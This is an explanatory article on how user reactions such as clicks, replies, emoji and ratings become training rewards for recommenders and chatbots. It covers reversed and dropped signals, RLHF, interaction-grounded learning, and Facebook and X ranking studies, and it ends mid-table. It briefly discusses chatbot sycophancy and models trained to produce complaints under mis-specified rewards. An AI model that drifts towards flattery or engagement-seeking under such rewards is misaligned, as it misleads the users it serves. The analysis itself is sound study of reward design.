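# When negative human feedback is recorded as positive reward

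## How user reactions become training signals

Many computer systems learn from their users' reactions. Online shops reorder their products according to what customers click, social networks pick posts according to what members like and share, and companies train chatbots partly on users' ratings. Training needs numbers, so somebody has to decide what number a click, a complaint or a thank-you becomes. When that decision goes wrong, a negative reaction sometimes trains the system to do more of what the user disliked, and sometimes it is left out of training.

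Suppose a shopper asks a store's chat assistant for running shoes in size 9. The assistant shows size 8, and the shopper types "I said size 9". A shop clerk would recognize this as a complaint, but the store's software logs it as one more message in an active conversation. If the store's engineers treat long conversations as a sign of a good assistant, the complaint raises the assistant's score.

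### From a reaction to a changed system

The complaint passed through four steps. A person reacted, software logged an event, a rule turned the event into a number, and training changed the system to increase that number, which is called the reward. The store should care about the true value, meaning how good the output was for the shopper, but the system does not observe this directly.

Errors can begin with the user's reaction itself, because people react for many reasons or don't react at all. A shopper might close the window and buy shoes elsewhere. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) gives standard examples from recommendation: a click may be an accident, a purchase may be a gift, and someone who never clicked on an item may never have seen it.

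Logging then removes detail from the reaction. A log entry might hold a time, a user number and a type of event, such as "message sent". If the log leaves out the message text, "I said size 9" and "perfect, thanks" become the same event. Logs also miss sessions in which the app crashed before sending its data.

A rule then turns the user's reaction into a training signal. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to training coding assistants on live users, contains a simple one. The assistant suggests some code, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it. If ten seconds pass without a Tab, or the programmer makes some other edit, the software records a rejection. This is usually sensible, but the software also records a rejection when the programmer has turned away to answer the phone. Such a rule can still do more good than harm if its errors are rare enough.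 The rule also determines the sign of the reaction, which is positive if it pushes the system towards the output and negative if it pushes the system away.

Finally, training reinforces whatever behavior raises the reward. If long conversations earn reward, an assistant that gets the size wrong at first can earn more than one that gets it right. The resulting change in behavior also affects customers who never complained, since the same model serves them all.

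### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a reaction a person gives to rate something, such as a star rating, a thumbs-down or a report. Implicit feedback is behaviour that a system's builders read as a rating although the person did not mean it as one, such as a click, a reply or a rephrased request. A shopper who tells an assistant "I said size 9" is giving implicit feedback, because the shopper is trying to get the right shoes rather than rate the assistant.

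The line between explicit and implicit feedback is not clear. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* counts a like as explicit feedback, while Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, count it as implicit. Li and colleagues also interviewed 34 users of apps such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and found people deliberately clicking on posts or hurrying past them to steer what the app would show next. Depending on the person, the same click can be idle behaviour or something close to a rating.

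Engagement is a broader term that covers any measured interaction with an item or a system, whatever the person intended or felt. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) includes both upvotes and downvotes among its examples of engagement. The paper came out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, and it explains fairly well why firms rely on implicit feedback.

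Platforms that rank posts by predicted engagement rely on clicks and viewing times mainly because they are plentiful. On most of those platforms, at most a few percent of users touch ranking controls such as "see less like this", not counting the follow button. Negative reactions are even rarer. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis at Facebook in which they were used about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Rating things takes effort, and the few people who do it tend to be more expressive, as Li and colleagues note from earlier research. Clicks and viewing times come from every user and take no extra effort. Platforms also have a commercial reason, because ranking by predicted engagement keeps people on a platform longer than showing them posts in chronological order.

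Some platforms try to get more out of explicit feedback by asking a small random sample of users whether a post was worth their time, then training a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions are a weak guide to any single person's view.

According to Li and colleagues, people give both positive and negative explicit feedback, but designers typically treat implicit feedback as positive. Implicit feedback is also more plentiful, so relying on it tends to bias the data toward positive signals.

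### How a recommender ranks

A recommender system chooses which items to show a user from a much larger pool. X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it has published much of the code for its feed. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the 2025 version. In that version, software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, both from accounts the user follows and from strangers. Models score each post, filters remove those that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and a last stage mixes in advertisements.

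The score is a weighted sum. A model that has learned from people's past behaviour predicts, for one user and one post, the probability of each of a list of actions. X (2026) names fifteen in the guide to its code, among them likes, replies, reposts, blocks, mutes and reports. Each action has a weight, and the software multiplies and adds:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

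Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights. Cunningham and colleagues describe a weighted sum like this as the typical core of a ranking algorithm, which often includes hundreds of further terms and adjustments.

X published its actual weights in August 2026. Social Media Today, relying on a reporter at Business Insider, gives 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, about 5 for a reply, −31 for a block and −234 for a report. One report does not cost a post 234 points, because the weight multiplies the predicted chance of a report, which is usually tiny. Here is the arithmetic for two invented posts, a photo of a garden and a quarrel about parking:

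| Action | Weight | Garden photo | Parking quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 2% |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 6% |
| Repost | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Report | −234 | 0% | 0.1% |
| **Score** | | **0.110** | **0.086** |

The garden scores slightly higher. But *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that the August release had cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5. With the old weight and everything else unchanged, the garden would score 0.195 and the quarrel 0.596, so the quarrel would rank first. The weights have continued to change since August. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the code from December 2026, Mick puts a like at 0.708 and a tap on "not interested" at −55.72, compared with −43.2 in August.

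The weight depends on the type of action, so a furious reply and a grateful one add the same amount unless another part of the system distinguishes them. The weights also aren't derived from true value. Platforms often want the weights that keep people coming back over the long run, but Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to estimate even those, because testing more than a few combinations would take many large, long experiments.

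### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The language models behind chatbots write new text rather than rank a fixed list of items. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains them to write text that gets high scores from a second model, which is trained on human judgments.

It begins with comparisons. Someone reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one, and the record of that choice is a preference label. Developers use many such labels to train a reward model, which reads a question and an answer and puts out a single number, its prediction of how highly a person would rate the answer. If r(A) and r(B) are the numbers for two answers, a common formula for the chance that a person prefers A is

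P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being the one chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scored answer's probability to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding ten points to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged. A label with the two answers swapped therefore pushes the worse answer's score up and the better one's down.

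The chatbot itself changes last. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. If this ran without any restraint, the chatbot could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a term that keeps the trained model's text close to the original model's. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) What training tries to increase, on average over the chatbot's answers, is

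r(answer) − β × ln(p_new / p_old)

where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the trained model and the original model give to the answer, and β sets how strict the penalty is. Suppose the trained model has become ten times as likely as the original to write a certain answer. The penalty on that answer is β × ln 10, or about 2.3β, so the change only pays if the answer scores at least that much better than the alternatives.

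The penalty for distance from the original model limits how far a mistaken reward can change the model, but it cannot correct the mistake because it contains no information about what people wanted.

The reward often combines several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes rating a model's responses on signals including whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI says that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape how the model behaves. Chatbot developers therefore face much the same problem as the engineers of a social media feed, who have to decide how much weight to give a user's report of a post relative to a like.

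### Learning from live users

In basic RLHF, the developer asks people to compare answers and uses their choices as labels. With deployment-time learning, a released model is instead updated from its users' reactions.

Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, does this with a model named Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the cycle. Software on the user's computer turns interactions into signals. Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of words or code) from use of the current version, distils them into rewards, and uses these to adjust the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine what it writes. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if it has not got noticeably worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can get a new version several times a day.

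Jackson and colleagues move quickly because training works better on reactions to the current model than on reactions to an older one, which may have behaved differently. Even with fresh data, they call the objective noisy and need large batches to see progress. The advantage of using real reactions is realism, because a simulated programming environment can copy a computer quite well but has much more trouble copying its user.

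The same speed gives a bad rule more chances to do harm. If the shoe store retrains its assistant every day and counts each extra message as reward, Monday's misunderstandings make Tuesday's assistant slightly more likely to misunderstand customers. Tuesday's conversations then supply the rewards for Wednesday's version. A stored set of preference labels, by contrast, doesn't change while someone checks it.

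### Three kinds of error

A reversed signal is a reaction that the system records as positive when it is evidence of low true value, or as negative when it is evidence of high true value. If the store rewards long conversations, the shopper's "I said size 9" is a reversed signal, because it increases the reward by lengthening the conversation even though it is evidence against the assistant's answer.

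A dropped signal is a negative reaction or a failure that never reaches training, so the remaining data look too favourable. For example, a hotel might email a questionnaire to every guest who checks out at the desk. A guest who leaves at midnight because of the noise, without checking out, never gets the email. The hotel's average of 4.6 stars may be accurate for the guests who answered, but it leaves out the one who left.

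A signal can also have the right sign but the wrong strength. Suppose one cook gives a recipe a thumbs-down because it lists grams instead of cups, and another does so because the ingredient list omits peanuts. If the recipe site records −1 for both, training will give the two complaints equal weight, even though an unlisted allergen is much more serious.

Giving a signal the wrong weight can have the same result as reversing it, because most systems add their signals together. In the example of the parking quarrel, the report always counted as negative, but the quarrel still reached the top of the feed once replies had enough weight. An engineer can at least look up the weights and argue about them. A dropped signal is harder to notice because nothing in the training data shows where the complaint should have been.

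## When a reaction counts for or against

Whether a reply should count for a post or against it depends on who tends to reply. A reply is evidence that a reader was satisfied only if satisfied readers reply more often than dissatisfied ones. The likelihood ratio compares the two rates:

likelihood ratio = P(reaction, if satisfied) / P(reaction, if dissatisfied)

If the ratio is above 1, the reaction should make an observer more confident that the person was satisfied. If it is below 1, the observer should be less confident, and a system that records the reaction as positive has reversed the signal. If it is exactly 1, the reaction is not evidence either way.

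### A post whose repliers are mostly pleased

Suppose that 3% of pleased readers and 9% of angry readers reply to a post, so the likelihood ratio of a reply, pleased to angry, is one third. The post pleases 80 of its 100 readers and angers the other 20. On average, the pleased readers send 2.4 replies and the angry readers send 1.8, so about 57% of replies come from pleased readers. When a given reader replies, an observer should therefore lower the probability that the reader is pleased from 80% to 57%.

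Replies are a good sign only if the people who replied were more likely to be pleased with the post than the readers who stayed silent. Since 81% of the silent readers were pleased, a survey showing that most repliers liked the post isn't enough for an engineer to conclude that replies are a good sign.

Positive feedback can also be mistaken for negative. Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, in *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems*, cite laboratory studies of news readers and Spotify listeners who disliked half of what they clicked on. A click still counts in an item's favour if the same people would have disliked more of the items they passed over, say 80%.

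A second post pleases only 50 of 100 readers. The pleased half sends 1.5 replies and the angry half sends 4.5, so this post gets 6.0 replies, compared with 4.2 for the better one. A system rewarded for each reply will pick the worse post.

### From one reader to a trained system

The likelihood ratio concerns one reader of one post, but training compares outputs. Training helps only if recorded reward and true value correlate positively across the outputs the system can choose between.

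For small changes there is a formula behind this. The best solution to RLHF with a KL penalty of strictness β multiplies the original probability of each output by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If β is large, the model moves only a little, and its average true value changes by about

covariance(reward, true value) / β

The covariance is the average of (reward − average reward) × (true value − average true value), and it always has the same sign as the correlation. It is negative for the two posts above because the post with more replies pleases fewer people.

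A reaction can fail the likelihood-ratio test on every single post and still be useful for choosing between posts. Some posts ask their readers a question, and these get more replies from everybody. Say that 20% of pleased readers and 26% of angry ones reply to a question. A feed has three posts to choose from:

| Post | Readers pleased | Replies per 100 readers |
|---|---|---|
| Poor statement | 50% | 6.0 |
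| Good question | 80% | 21.2 |
| Poor question | 50% | 23.0 |

If the feed starts by showing the three posts equally often, replies correlate positively with true value, even though angry readers reply to each post more than pleased ones do. Training on replies therefore helps at first, mostly by removing the poor statement, and the share of pleased readers rises from 60% to a little over 62%. Once the statement is nearly gone, the feed shows almost only the two questions, and the worse one gets more replies. The correlation turns negative, and further training lowers the share of pleased readers towards 50%.

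The sign changed in this example because training changed which posts were competing, even though nobody changed their habits. A check that passed before training can therefore fail later. Changes to a product can also alter what a reaction means. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) points out that watching a video presumably became a weaker signal once Twitter started playing videos automatically.

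### Two explanations of the same data

All of this arithmetic assumed that somebody knew how many readers were pleased. A platform usually knows only the number of replies, and two opposite explanations can fit that number equally well:

| | Pleased by first post | Pleased by second post | Pleased readers who reply | Angry readers who reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies are mostly complaints | 80% | 50% | 3% | 9% |
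| Replies are mostly praise | 20% | 50% | 9% | 3% |

In both rows, the first post gets 4.2 replies per 100 readers and the second gets 6.0. Rewarding replies therefore promotes the worse post if the upper row is true and the better one if the lower row is true. Collecting more replies will not show which row is true, since both predict the same reply rates.

Whether a reaction counts for or against is an identification problem, because no amount of feedback data can determine the answer on its own. Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022) state the problem in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* for any system in which satisfaction has two values. Every such environment has a counterpart in which satisfied and dissatisfied are swapped but the feedback is identical. Choosing between the two requires an anchor, which is a fact from outside the data that ties at least one reaction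 or situation to true value.

Milli and colleagues, two of whom worked at Twitter during the research, used Twitter's "See less often" button as their anchor. Users could press it on any notification about a tweet, and the researchers assumed that nobody does so on a notification they value. They then fitted a statistical model to three days of notification data to estimate how likely a user was to have valued a notification, given each thing the user did with it. The starting probability was 50%, so a behaviour with a higher estimate is evidence that the user valued the notification.

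They tried several versions of the model. Two of them differed in a single assumption, namely whether clicking on or opening a notification makes a person more likely to go on and press "See less often":

| Behaviour | Without the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked the notification | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watched the video | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Followed a link in the tweet | 0.320 | 0.836 |
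| Replied | 0.570 | 0.932 |

On the same data, a click counts against a notification in one version of the model and for it in the other. This happens because people often have to open a tweet to find out that they don't want it, so clicks and presses of "See less often" tend to occur together. A model that doesn't account for this treats the click itself as a sign of dislike.

The second version is more believable, but Milli and colleagues preferred it partly because its results matched their expectation that everything except opting out of notifications should count in favour. So the positive sign of a click came partly from their judgment, not only from the anchor. They also assumed that notifications sent at random had no value and that half of those picked by Twitter's algorithm had some. They acknowledge that an algorithm trained to get clicks may get more of them for reasons unrelated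 to value.

If the second version is right, replies to these notifications were strong evidence of value, unlike the replies in the invented example. Whether a reply is good or bad depends on the case. Anchors need checking too. Milli and colleagues warn against using Twitter's "favorite" button as one, because people also pressed it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation.

### Interaction-grounded learning

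An anchor can also be a fact about the system's own performance. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) was motivated by devices such as a prosthetic arm that must learn from its user's signals whether it made the right movement. In each round the learner observes a situation, chooses one of several actions and observes feedback. The user's satisfaction is 0 or 1, and the learner never sees it. The learner has to find a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and at the same time a decoder, which turns feedback into an estimate of satisfaction.

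The method rests on three assumptions:

- The feedback contains information about satisfaction.
- Once satisfaction is fixed, the feedback doesn't depend on the situation or the action, so a pleased user reacts in the same way whatever the reason.
- Actions chosen at random usually fail.

It would be no use to look for the policy and decoder with the highest decoded satisfaction, because a decoder that reads all feedback as praise would win. Xie and colleagues instead maximise the improvement over a policy that they know to be bad, such as choosing at random. Under the second assumption this comes to

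decoded improvement = (V − V_bad) × (D₁ − D₀)

where V and V_bad are the shares of rounds in which the two policies satisfy the user, D₁ is the decoder's average output when the user is satisfied, and D₀ is its average output when the user is not. The two posts in the earlier example obey the same equation. If the decoder simply counts replies, D₁ − D₀ is 0.03 − 0.09 = −0.06. Replacing the post that pleases 80% with the one that pleases 50% changes V by −0.30. The product is +0.018, the 1.8 extra replies per 100 readers that made the worse post look better.

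A policy that does worse than random choice can look like an improvement if the decoder is also reversed, because the two negatives multiply to a positive. The third assumption keeps this false improvement smaller than the real one. Suppose there are ten actions and only one is right, so random choice succeeds 10% of the time. A perfect policy with a correct decoder improves on that by 0.9, while a policy that always fails, paired with a fully reversed decoder, can show an improvement of only 0.1. With two actions, random choice succeeds half the time, both pairs show an improvement of 0.5, and the method cannot tell them apart.

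Xie and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. The learner guessed which digit a picture showed. It then received a picture of a 1 if the guess was right and a picture of a 0 if it was wrong, without being told which of the two meant success. After 60,000 random guesses, it identified 82.2% of digits correctly. A learner that was told whether each guess was right did only slightly better, at 85.6%, and one that was told the correct digit every time reached 90.6%.

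Sorting the feedback into groups would have been enough in that experiment, but not in general. Xie and colleagues describe ten versions of the task, one for each digit. In version 7, the learner gets a picture of a 7 after a right guess and a picture of any other digit after a wrong one. If the guesses are random, every digit appears equally often in all ten versions, so the learner can't tell from the pictures alone which version is running. It has to use the connection between its guesses and the pictures that follow them.

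The sign is reliable only once there is enough data, so in the version of the experiment that learned as it went along, the program guessed at random for the first 4,000 rounds before acting on what it had learned.

### Where the assumptions break

The requirement that random actions usually fail fits digit guessing better than it fits a good product. A chatbot's draft answers might be good enough that a randomly chosen one satisfies 80% of users. By the arithmetic above, a correct decoder could then show an improvement of at most 0.2, while a reversed decoder paired with a policy that always fails could show 0.8. The method would therefore treat complaints as positive reward and train the chatbot to produce them. An engineer could avoid this by specifying that the baseline is good, but would have to know that beforehand.

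The assumption about feedback is also easily violated, since people's reactions usually depend on what they are reacting to. Xie and colleagues examined this in 2022 with simulated brain scans. In the simulation, a person imagines a 7, an 8 or a 9, the program displays a guess, and the scan mixes the person's perception of the displayed number with their judgment of whether it matches. The original method was right about 33% of the time, the same as guessing. On 271 standard classification datasets where the feedback also included the chosen action, it averaged 15.7% accuracy, worse than giving the same answer every time (25.3%).

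Their revised method handles each action separately. It first splits the feedback into two groups without deciding which is the good one. Then it tests the resulting decoder on a baseline policy that the designer knows satisfies the user less than half the time. If the decoder rates the baseline as satisfying the user more than half the time, the program reverses the decoder's labels. In the brain-scan task the method reached 89.1% with little noise and 64.3% with more, and on the classification datasets it averaged 35.7%, against 58.0% for a learner that saw the true reward. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Hu, Farnia and Leung, 2024) keeps the original assumption but trains the decoder to enforce it, and reports better results than the earlier methods in several simulations.

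Users of a recommender also differ in how they react. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Mineiro and colleagues, 2023) allows for this, provided that each user expresses a given feeling in the same way whatever the content. Its method predicts which item was shown from the user's identity and reaction. Suppose a feed shows ten posts equally often, so each has a 10% chance of being the one on screen. A user skips a post, and the skip raises the probability that it was the one about a parking dispute to 35%. If users are indifferent more than half the time, learning that a user was indifferent can at most double the probability of any post, here to 20%. The skip must therefore reflect a stronger feeling.

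In a simulation with 100 users and a vocabulary of 100 words, half the users said good words when they were satisfied and the other half said them when they were dissatisfied. The program separated the two groups cleanly.

A system that recognised only "satisfied" and "not satisfied" could not tell a strong like from a strong dislike, because both are rare compared with indifference. When Maghakian and colleagues tested this design on a real image recommender with hundreds of millions of users, it sometimes pursued obviously negative reactions and raised dislikes to 1.34 times the level of the company's existing system. In the earlier workshop paper's simulation, the same design alternated between pleasing and displeasing users.

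The remedy was to add a third state, indifference, and to assume that a dislike is never a sign of satisfaction. Among strong reactions, the workshop version scores a dislike as −1 and gives anything else a provisional positive reward, α. In one simulation, displeased users pressed dislike only 20% of the time and skipped the rest. A displeasing item then earns 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × α on average, which is negative as long as α is below 0.25. With a suitable α, the few explicit dislikes are enough for the method to count these users' skips as negative too.

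On the real recommender, the three-state version did about as well as the company's hand-designed reward. Maghakian and colleagues write that it did better, but the uncertainty ranges for clicks, likes and dislikes all include no change. Matching a carefully tuned reward without access to it is a good result. In a separate comparison, a system trained on clicks alone received 1.31 times as many dislikes as the baseline, while the three-state version received 0.92 times as many.

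In a simulation based on Facebook news posts, Maghakian and colleagues used the angry reaction as their definitely negative signal. That signal can be wrong too, because a reader may be angry about an event but glad to have read about it.

Later theory has extended the method without removing the need for an anchor. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) gives the first mathematical guarantees for users who react differently from one another. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends these to interactions with several steps, such as a conversation that brings a single reaction at the end. In one of its simulations, the feedback had the correct sign in 70% of episodes and the reversed sign in the rest. The learner could observe which kind of episode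 it was in, but not which kind had the reversed sign. Its average reward approached 0.7, compared with 0.729 for the best possible policy. In a test on restaurant and film bookings, it reached 0.95 out of 1.

Zhang and colleagues still assume that most actions fail wherever the choice of action matters. When every action leads to the same result, as when an assistant can only say "I don't know", the value of that result cannot be learned from the feedback, so the designer has to supply it.

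### Reactions as choices

Another way to find the sign of a reaction is to consider what else the person could have done. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every reaction as a choice from a set of options, even if the person never thought of it as one. The designer has to specify the options and say which behaviour of the system each one stands for. A person then picks option c with probability

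P(c) = e^(k × value of c) / sum of e^(k × value) over all the options

where k measures how reliably people choose what is best for them. With two answers as the options and k = 1, this is the formula that reward models use for preference labels.

A person can press a robot's off switch, which stands for the robot stopping where it is, or do nothing, which stands for the robot carrying on. Pressing the switch is therefore evidence that the person preferred a stationary robot to whatever it was about to do. Similarly, the message "I said size 9" stands for a page of size 9 shoes. The shopper sent it instead of accepting the page of size 8, so it counts against that page no matter how much it lengthens the conversation.

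The meaning of praise and punishment is less obvious. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations. On this reading, a thumbs-down means the output was worse than the person expected, though it may still have been quite good. If expectations rise as a system improves, an answer that once received a thumbs-up could later receive a thumbs-down.

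The approach depends on knowing which options a person considered, and designers often can't see them. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they noticed only its flashy wrapping. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. An app could cause the same error by hiding its "not interested" button in a menu. If its designers assume that everyone knows about the button, an angry reply will look like a choice to join in rather than reject the post.

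Freedman and colleagues measured the damage with simulated people and robots on small grids containing lava. In the worst case, a person had only two bad routes to choose from and demonstrated the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that the person had chosen from a different set, in which every other route was shorter and had less lava. It therefore concluded that the person wanted long routes through lava, when the person wanted the opposite.

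This happened when the robot wrongly assumed that the person could choose the best option and also left out some options the person really had. The average loss from the wrong assumption was then 2.06, in units of the robot's reward, and the largest was 24.7. When the robot instead counted all of the person's real options plus some extra ones, including the best, the average loss was 0.23 and the largest was 1.6.

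The median loss was zero in every category, so a wrong set of options often did no harm. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers who are unsure should assume too many options rather than too few, since a larger set is more likely to include something worse than what the person chose. But they drew most of their option sets at random, and real people overlook options more systematically. In the one experiment with a realistic bias, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and that alone made the robot's conclusions badly wrong.

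## Anger and argument counted as interest

Facebook and X have both treated angry reactions as a sign that people wanted more of whatever had angered them. The reactions were an emoji at Facebook and mainly replies at X. Leaked documents show how Facebook's staff came to see the mistake.

### Facebook's angry emoji

In 2016 Facebook added five emoji reactions to its like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. From 2017 its ranking formula counted each emoji reaction as five likes, according to documents leaked by the former employee Frances Haugen and reported in the Washington Post (Merrill and Oremus, 2021, *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*). Facebook expected posts with many emoji reactions to keep people on the site. According to Nieman Lab (2021), it also reasoned that choosing an emoji takes an extra step, so the post must have made a stronger impression than one that got a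 like.

Opening the emoji menu to pick a reaction probably shows a stronger feeling than tapping "like", but it doesn't show which feeling. Someone who picks an angry face may feel the opposite of someone who taps "like".

Early on, one employee asked on an internal message board whether the new weights would fill the feed with controversial posts rather than agreeable ones. Another warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague answered, "It's possible." In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

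Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* describes how Facebook reduced the weight of angry reactions in steps. In 2018 Facebook cut the value of an angry reaction from five likes to four. In 2019 it began to demote posts that drew an unusually large share of angry reactions. In 2020 it revised the weights of all the reactions, and by the end of that year love and sad counted as two likes each, haha and wow as one and a half, and angry as zero.

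Demotion had worked less well than its designers hoped. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. Facebook could halve the score of a post that its software classified as bad, which was enough to push most posts far down the feed. But a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and they stayed at the top of the feed even when those scores were halved.

Setting the weight to zero had clearer results. Facebook's data scientists found that users got less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity stayed the same. The steady activity suggests that Facebook had gained little from rewarding anger, even by its own commercial measure. It is weaker evidence about whether users were happier, because activity is also a form of engagement.

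Techdirt objects that the Washington Post's headline suggests Facebook had singled out anger for promotion, when all five emoji had the same weight and angry was the least used. The Cato Institute adds that people used love about 25 to 30 times as often as angry, so love affected the ranking far more. It also defends giving emoji extra weight, arguing that a rarely chosen emoji is a stronger signal of interest than the default like.

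The objection is right about Facebook's intentions. According to the documents, the company gave every emoji the same weight without checking whether each deserved a positive one. But it was still doubtful that anger should count as positive, and angry reactions can be rare across the whole site yet common on particular posts. Suppose a false rumour about a vaccine gets 100 likes, 20 loves and 300 angry faces. If the formula simply adds one point per like and five per emoji, the rumour earns 1,700 points, 1,500 of them from anger. A wedding photo with 100 likes and 250 loves earns 1,350. The rumour would rank above the wedding photo even if anger were very rare elsewhere.

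A better argument for giving anger some positive weight is that people also use the angry face on news of an injustice that they are glad to have heard about. Techdirt notes that Facebook employees raised the role of anger in protest movements against corrupt governments. The same emoji can mean "this is a bad post" or "this is an important post about something bad". When a company can't tell these apart, zero is a sensible weight. It discards some information, but it avoids promoting bad posts or demoting important ones because they drew angry reactions.

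### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Elon Musk, the owner of X, described a similar problem in September 2024. He wrote that X assumes people who forward a post to friends like it a lot, because forwarding takes effort. If they forwarded it out of outrage, "we are currently not smart enough to realise that" (NDTV, 2024). Two years later, copying a post's link to share it had the largest positive weight in X's published formula, at 20, which was 40 times the weight of a like.

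Musk's admission doesn't show how much such errors change what people see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, measured this from outside the company in February 2023, when X was still called Twitter. Unlike in the earlier study of Twitter notifications, which Smitha Milli also led, they asked users directly for their opinion of each tweet.

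The researchers recruited 806 US Twitter users. A browser extension covered the page while it collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they said what emotions the author was expressing, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

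The second set is important because a person who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets however Twitter ranks them. Any difference between the two sets comes from the algorithm's selection. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets in the chronological set varied among themselves:

| Algorithm's tweets compared with the latest tweets | All tweets | Political tweets |
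|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter's algorithm did slightly better than a chronological feed over all tweets, but worse on political ones. So engagement was not a reversed signal for every kind of tweet, and an engineer who looked only at the overall average would have concluded that the ranking was working. Twitter's own experiments also suggested that it was, since people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed.

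Milli and colleagues expected the algorithm's tweets to make people happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankings keep users coming back. Readers felt a little happier (+0.12), but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. The tweets the algorithm selected were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, and they left readers with a lower opinion of that side.

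The study can't show which reaction Twitter had misread, because the algorithm combined predictions of about ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. Each answered questions about some twenty tweets in a row, which is a more deliberate way of reading than scrolling.

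The researchers then used the answers to build a third feed. They scored the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated (1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no") and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, and its readers were happier. However, most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and tweets from the other side became rarer.

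Explicit feedback fixed the error about what people wanted, but some of what they wanted was to hear from people who agreed with them. That result may not carry over to a real platform, which has far more than twenty tweets to choose from. In a variant of the third feed, the researchers broke ties against tweets hostile to the other side, which sharply reduced hostility without the extra exposure to the reader's own side.

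### Values and replies on X

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, came closer to identifying the reaction responsible. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected each person's "For You" feed, which X's algorithm ranks, along with posts from the accounts the person followed. Participants also reported how much they cared about 19 basic values from a standard psychology scale, including tradition, caring and dominance. A language model trained on human judgments labelled the values each post expressed.

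With these labels the researchers could estimate which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the For You feed. Posts that expressed tradition, obedience to rules or concern for a secure society were more likely to appear there, and posts that expressed caring or dependability were less likely. They compared this ranking of values with each person's own, using a rank correlation, which is +1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

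People's values correlated at +0.302 with the values in posts by the accounts they followed, and at −0.150 with the values that X amplified. Users had chosen accounts that broadly suited them, and X's selection from those accounts then leaned slightly the other way. The pattern differed by party, and so did the values in the posts that people reacted to:

| Correlation with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
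|---|---|---|
| What X amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| What the user reposted | +0.408 | +0.284 |
| What the user liked | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| What the user replied to | −0.070 | +0.056 |

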